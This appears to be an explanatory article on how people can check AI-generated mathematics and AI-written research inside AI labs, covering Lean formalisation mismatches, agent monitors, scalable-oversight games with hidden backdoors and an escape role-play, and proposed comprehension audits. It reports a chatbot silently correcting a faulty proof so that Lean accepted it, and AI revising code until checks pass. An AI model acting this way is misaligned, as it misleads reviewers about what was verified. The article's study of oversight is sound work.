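A correct statement with a valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true. It does not show that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof based on this factorisation:

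p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

The faulty factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1. When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

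In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The claim is that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that writing and checking it in the proof assistant Lean took another 17 hours. Flyspeck, the project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, took more than a decade. The two projects are not directly comparable, but formalization has clearly become much faster.

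Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. One lemma, a smaller result used in the main proof, bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They argue that Lean has not checked the paper's contents, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

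They trace such mismatches to how the AI writes the code. It revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and it doesn't have to keep the paper's reasoning. If the written argument is wrong, the AI even has an incentive to find another one. Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the outlet that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

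The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the lemma in another proof would be relying on a bound that the Lean code does not establish. Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the two versions by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. When they asked ChatGPT about that lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, though a person still had to confirm it.

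They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This limit applies only to methods meant to work for all texts, so it does not prevent an expert from checking a particular paper.

### How much work remains

Refereeing times for mathematics papers vary greatly, so this estimate uses invented figures of 40 hours to read a manuscript fully and 2 hours to check a formal statement. It also assumes that one person works 1,600 hours a year and that 42% of all manuscripts have a Lean proof, although the published 42% refers to main results.

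| What people check | Hours for 722 manuscripts | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Every manuscript in full | 28,880 | 18 |
| Statements where there is a Lean proof, the rest in full | 17,366 | 11 |
| Statements only, if every manuscript had a Lean proof | 1,444 | 0.9 |

Let c be the share of manuscripts with a Lean proof, s the time to check a statement and r the time to read a manuscript in full. Then:

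share of reading time saved = c × (1 − s ÷ r)

With these figures the saving is 40%. Even if checking a statement took no time, the saving could not exceed 42%, so the main obstacle to a larger saving is the work that has no Lean proof. A statement that depends on many new definitions would take longer than two hours to check. If each statement took ten hours, the saving would fall to about 32%.

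Reviewers could start with the statements that already have Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof, and checking their statements would take one person 312 hours, or a little over two months. Several people would have to share the work, because few mathematicians know enough about every field involved. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

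Computers can reduce the remaining work by checking formal proofs, an option that job centres and insurers don't have. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs, and for each one a reader can check just the statement instead of reading the whole proof. This helps readers who only want to know whether a result is true, but anyone who wants to use the written argument still has to read it.

### Whether a correct proof is enough

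Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard University, welcomed the release as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof. If a computer can confirm that results are true, experts can spend their time on what the results mean and what follows from them. They can also safely build on a theorem before they understand its proof. For example, a physicist who needs to know the densest way to pack balls can use the answer without reading Flyspeck's code.

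Other mathematicians object that they read proofs mainly to learn methods they can use elsewhere. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, Infobae reports, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

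The Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's mass release of full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems a show of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The objection applies even if every result is correct, so more Lean proofs would not resolve it. AI researchers face a similar loss of understanding when AI does part of their work.

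An AI system could translate a Lean proof back into ordinary mathematical language, but somebody would have to check that the explanation matched the code. Bastounis and colleagues consider this as difficult as translating faithfully into Lean. A rough explanation may still help an expert find the main idea, as long as she does not treat it as verified.

OpenAI's advisory group described the release as the beginning of a process and said people needed time to understand the work (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)). OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help them understand it. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October that AI companies were doing only part of the job.

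OpenAI has handled one later result more cautiously. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and five physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times. If they read two pages an hour, each would need about 14 working weeks to read it once. Holding the proof back spares other mathematicians another unchecked claim, but also prevents them from helping to find errors.

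## Human understanding of AI-written research inside AI laboratories

Mathematicians can leave part of the checking to Lean. AI companies have no equivalent for most of their research, such as a change to how they train a model or a conclusion from an experiment. AI systems now do much of this research, and the results shape the next generation of AI. An unnoticed flaw can end up in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company may then be unable to detect it, and would have to retrain the model to remove it.

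### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review "has become a new bottleneck". As a hypothetical example, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need a full eight-hour day to read eight times as much at the same depth.

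Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Let w be the share of the original time that people spent writing code, and s the factor by which writing becomes faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − w) + w ÷ s)

If writing took 80% of the time and review 20%, writing ten times as fast would make the whole process 3.6 times as fast. Even instant writing could make it only five times as fast. To go beyond that, a company has to review faster or review less.

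Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then a new model, had quadrupled their output, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Reviewers still have to read the extra lines, whether or not they are useful.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 ("leads") for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its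 course and approves the output. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close direction.

Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can meet the definition of "leads" without understanding the work. The index therefore does not distinguish between someone who reads the code closely and someone who glances at the results.

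Anthropic also described how it monitors the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People receive about 50 of them. This triage is far more extreme than in Swedish breast screening, where a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. People can easily read 50 transcripts a week, but the figures Mint reports don't include a detection rate for either system.

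OpenAI publishes similar measurements, including how often a person had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest either company comes to measuring understanding. But an engineer may intervene because she read the code and found a mistake, or just because the program crashed.

A falling intervention rate is equally ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Less attentive staff would make fewer corrections, so either carelessness or better work could raise the measured success rate.

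All these figures come from the companies. Both sell coding agents, so they benefit commercially from reports of large productivity gains. Their employees' admissions are harder to explain as advertising. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code now. These remarks are credible as personal accounts, but nobody has published how many researchers would agree.

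### Too much to read and too hard to judge

A reviewer may fail to check AI work because she doesn't have time to read it all, or because she can't tell whether it is right even after reading it. Hiring more reviewers or slowing the AI's output helps with the first problem, but does little about the second if none of the reviewers can judge the work. An employer could find out which problem it has by giving a reviewer one item with deliberately planted errors and as much time as she wants. If she finds the kinds of errors she misses under her normal workload, she is probably short of time rather than ability.

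In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one type of error in Anthropic's software a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An expert could probably judge any one of these fixes, but reading them all would take ten working weeks at half an hour each (an illustrative figure).

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. In some fields, though, such work may follow soon after. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem for reviewers, since an expert who could not have found an answer may still be able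 to follow a good explanation of it.

A randomised trial at Yale University suggests that people don't always benefit from a model better than they are. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34.

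The models also did these tasks alone. The weaker ones scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7, and people who worked with them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 or higher, but people who worked with them also scored about 4.3, even though they had access to a better answer than the one they handed in.

Participants in the trial worked with a chatbot, and may have used it for only part of a task or rewritten its output. They were not asked to approve finished answers, so the trial did not test human review. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, but he did not test the causes. Pay may have played a part, since every grade from 5 upwards earned the same bonus and nobody had a financial reason to aim for 7, but that can't explain why the average stayed below 5. With only 13 models, the trial could also have missed a modest improvement.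 Still, if professionals often fail to recognise an answer that is better than theirs, they may also not notice when an answer only looks better.

### How weaker overseers can check stronger systems

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace how the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of human oversight when training AI, where that oversight is limited and a shortage of time can be one of the limits. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most research on scalable oversight now addresses work that is too difficult for people to check, rather than work they lack the time to check.

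Debate is one such method, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who may know less than either of them. The judge might not find a flaw in an argument without help, but may recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each between a guard and an opponent who tries to defeat the guard's oversight. In debate, the guard is the judge. In the backdoor game, the guard has to notice a malfunction that the opponent has hidden in a short program. The other two games are Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it.

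The researchers gave each model a rating in each game, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H:

chance that the guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, general ability helped opponents more than guards because more capable opponents more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

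One proposal for overseeing a much stronger system is to proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game. The formula gives these chances of success:

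| Number of stages | If equally able guards and opponents are evenly matched | If guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Adding stages of oversight improves it when the overseer has the easier job and makes it worse otherwise. Even when the overseer has the easier job, too many stages add more chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues used the results of their four games to estimate how often staged oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game, and these rates fell further for stronger systems. The researchers contrast this with American nuclear power rules, which require the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

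All the guards were AI models, so the study does not measure how well people would do. The backdoors were often obvious to a human reader, and an AI pretending to escape may behave very differently from one that is really trying to. These limits make the exact percentages unreliable as forecasts, but they are no reason to expect oversight to keep working by itself as systems improve.

Anthropic describes a more encouraging result from April 2026. Claude agents worked on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success on this problem has a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The measure is:

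share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment, recovered 97%; their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring criteria, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

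The experiment made progress on the problem of judging AI work, but it also produced 800 hours of AI research for people to understand. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that uses scalable oversight protocols in its operations, and of no research on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

### When an AI assistant reads first

An AI assistant can read all of the output, but it can still miss errors. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the tool on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which engineers had missed. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate.

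The benefit of the assistant depends on whether the reviewer still reads the work herself. If she does, she can catch some of the errors the assistant misses. If she reads only what it flags, she saves time but has to trust it about everything else. If a hypothetical assistant flagged 80% of the errors, she could catch at most 80%, however careful she was. People who read 50 of Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts depend on the automated review in the same way.

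Some OpenAI staff already seem to rely on such an arrangement. A researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that they have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. The Miami Herald warns that when the same family of models writes and checks a company's code, the company gives up the separation of builder and auditor, one of the oldest rules in security.

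Trusting an assistant can be reasonable if someone has measured how often it fails. Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did, and the Swedish screening program went through a large trial. A laboratory can keep measuring its assistant by planting known errors in the work it reviews and by having people read a random sample of what it passed. The sample can stay small, but its readers must be skilled enough to recognise mistakes.

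### How overseers can lose their skills

Bodkin and colleagues quote Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi (2026), who argue that current ways of developing and deploying AI agents fail to support effective human oversight and contribute to its decline.

The World Economic Forum article argues, much as Bainbridge does, that overseers lose skills they no longer practise. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing her own may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. As a system improves, it takes over more of the work, so its overseers may become less able to do their job.

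The evidence that AI use harms people's skills is stronger for those who are still learning than for experts. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Results from bowel examinations in Poland suggest that experts lose skills they already have, but a change in patients could also explain the results.

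Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few programmers could check the machine code their compiler produces, and hardly anyone asks them to. But compilers follow fixed rules and have usually been tested for years, whereas an AI agent may do a task well one day and badly the next. Until agents are as dependable as compilers, somebody needs the skill to notice when their work is bad.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. It also suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job alone. That standard may be too strict for research that only a large group of agents could complete, but an employer could reasonably expect a researcher to explain what the agents did, and can test that.

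### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose such a test, called a comprehension audit. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate about a thesis. Each audit covers a whole "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, however much of it the AI did.

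The auditors need the technical qualifications of experts in the field and enough time inside the company to learn its methods. They first select a contribution and study its code, experiments and records without telling the team. They then schedule a meeting at short notice, so that team members who don't understand the work have no time to learn it.

In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose their answers. They must disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the contribution, because the auditors want to know what the team understood at the time.

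No single person has to know everything. For each important question, at least one member of the team must be able to give an adequate answer. The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and research process | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and evidence of proper care |
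| Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | No more than the field in general understands |

The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less important area and must close it by a deadline. A single critical gap can cause a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

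A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting is not held in time, the company puts the work on hold as if the team had failed. Individuals are not supposed to face discipline or worse performance reviews, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to understand a high-risk system, and a comprehension audit would check whether the overseers do understand it.

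### Why 17 audits can be enough

The number of audits does not have to grow with the amount of research. Suppose a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose n contributions at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. The table gives the number of audits needed at other failure rates. Bodkin and colleagues calculated every row except the one for 1%, which follows from the same formula.

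| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula uses the share of contributions that would fail, not the total number. It is exact only for a very large total, but the total makes little difference. If a laboratory completed 100 contributions and 25 would fail, 17 audits would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one failure. With 100,000 contributions and the same failure rate, the chance would be 99.2%.

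The audits would still leave most failures undiscovered. If 100 of 400 contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would find about four of them. If 10,000 of 40,000 would fail, 17 audits would still find about four. The auditors would learn that people had widely stopped understanding the research, but they would not find every error, and they would almost certainly miss a single dangerous experiment among thousands.

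Finding one failure is also weak evidence of a widespread problem. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. The number of failures is more informative. At a failure rate of 25%, the auditors would find three or more 84% of the time, compared with 5% of the time at a rate of 5%. Seventeen passes would not prove that failures are rare, because that result would occur about one time in 20 even if 16% of contributions would fail.

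These calculations assume that auditors recognise every failure of understanding. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the chance of finding at least one failure would fall from 99% to 90%. The auditors also have to sample from the whole laboratory, since 17 audits of the same three teams would reveal little about the others.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review. They found fewer review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects. Warning signs are more useful when failures are rare, because finding a failure by random selection then takes many audits.

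The number of audits can stay the same, but each one may take longer. If AI lets a team produce a contribution with 500 pull requests instead of 50, the auditors have much more to study before the meeting. They may use AI to explore the material, but they have to understand it well enough to question the team and justify the grade. Otherwise they would have the same lack of understanding that the audit is supposed to detect in the team.

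### Objections to the audits

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. They recommend a pilot without binding consequences at a leading AI company. The pilot could show whether different auditors give the same team the same grade. It would reveal less about how teams behave when failing an audit would delay a product launch, because they would then have a strong reason to rehearse their answers, even if nobody faced personal punishment.

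Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that an outside body should choose the auditors, but few organisations have the expertise, and those that do have only a handful of laboratories as potential customers. Existing plans could provide some of the access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the research.

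Researchers could also take the blame for a workload their managers imposed, much as Green fears for officials who oversee government algorithms. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the consequences fall on the organisation and that the whole team shares responsibility. This formally protects individuals, but if a team's failure stops a release, colleagues and managers may still hold it against the team.

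The prospect of an audit could improve even work that no auditor examines. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The chance that auditors will choose a particular contribution shrinks as output grows, from 4% with 400 contributions to 0.04% with 40,000. But if the laboratory has 50 teams and auditors visit 17 of them each quarter, each team has about a one-in-three chance of an audit that quarter, however much it produces.

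The most basic objection is that research can be correct even if nobody understands it. If AI reviewers had already found every serious fault, an audit could delay a safe release without preventing any harm. Some researchers and a start-up called Recursive aim to automate AI research completely, without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that neither these researchers nor Recursive have solved the safety problem yet, as both acknowledge, so a company has no good reason to accept AI review as sufficient.

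Understanding does not guarantee correct work, since a team could explain its design very well and still have missed a serious bug in one of 500 pull requests. A pilot could examine how closely the two are related by recording faults later found in contributions that passed the audit and in those that failed. At 17 audits a quarter, collecting enough cases for a useful comparison would probably take several years.
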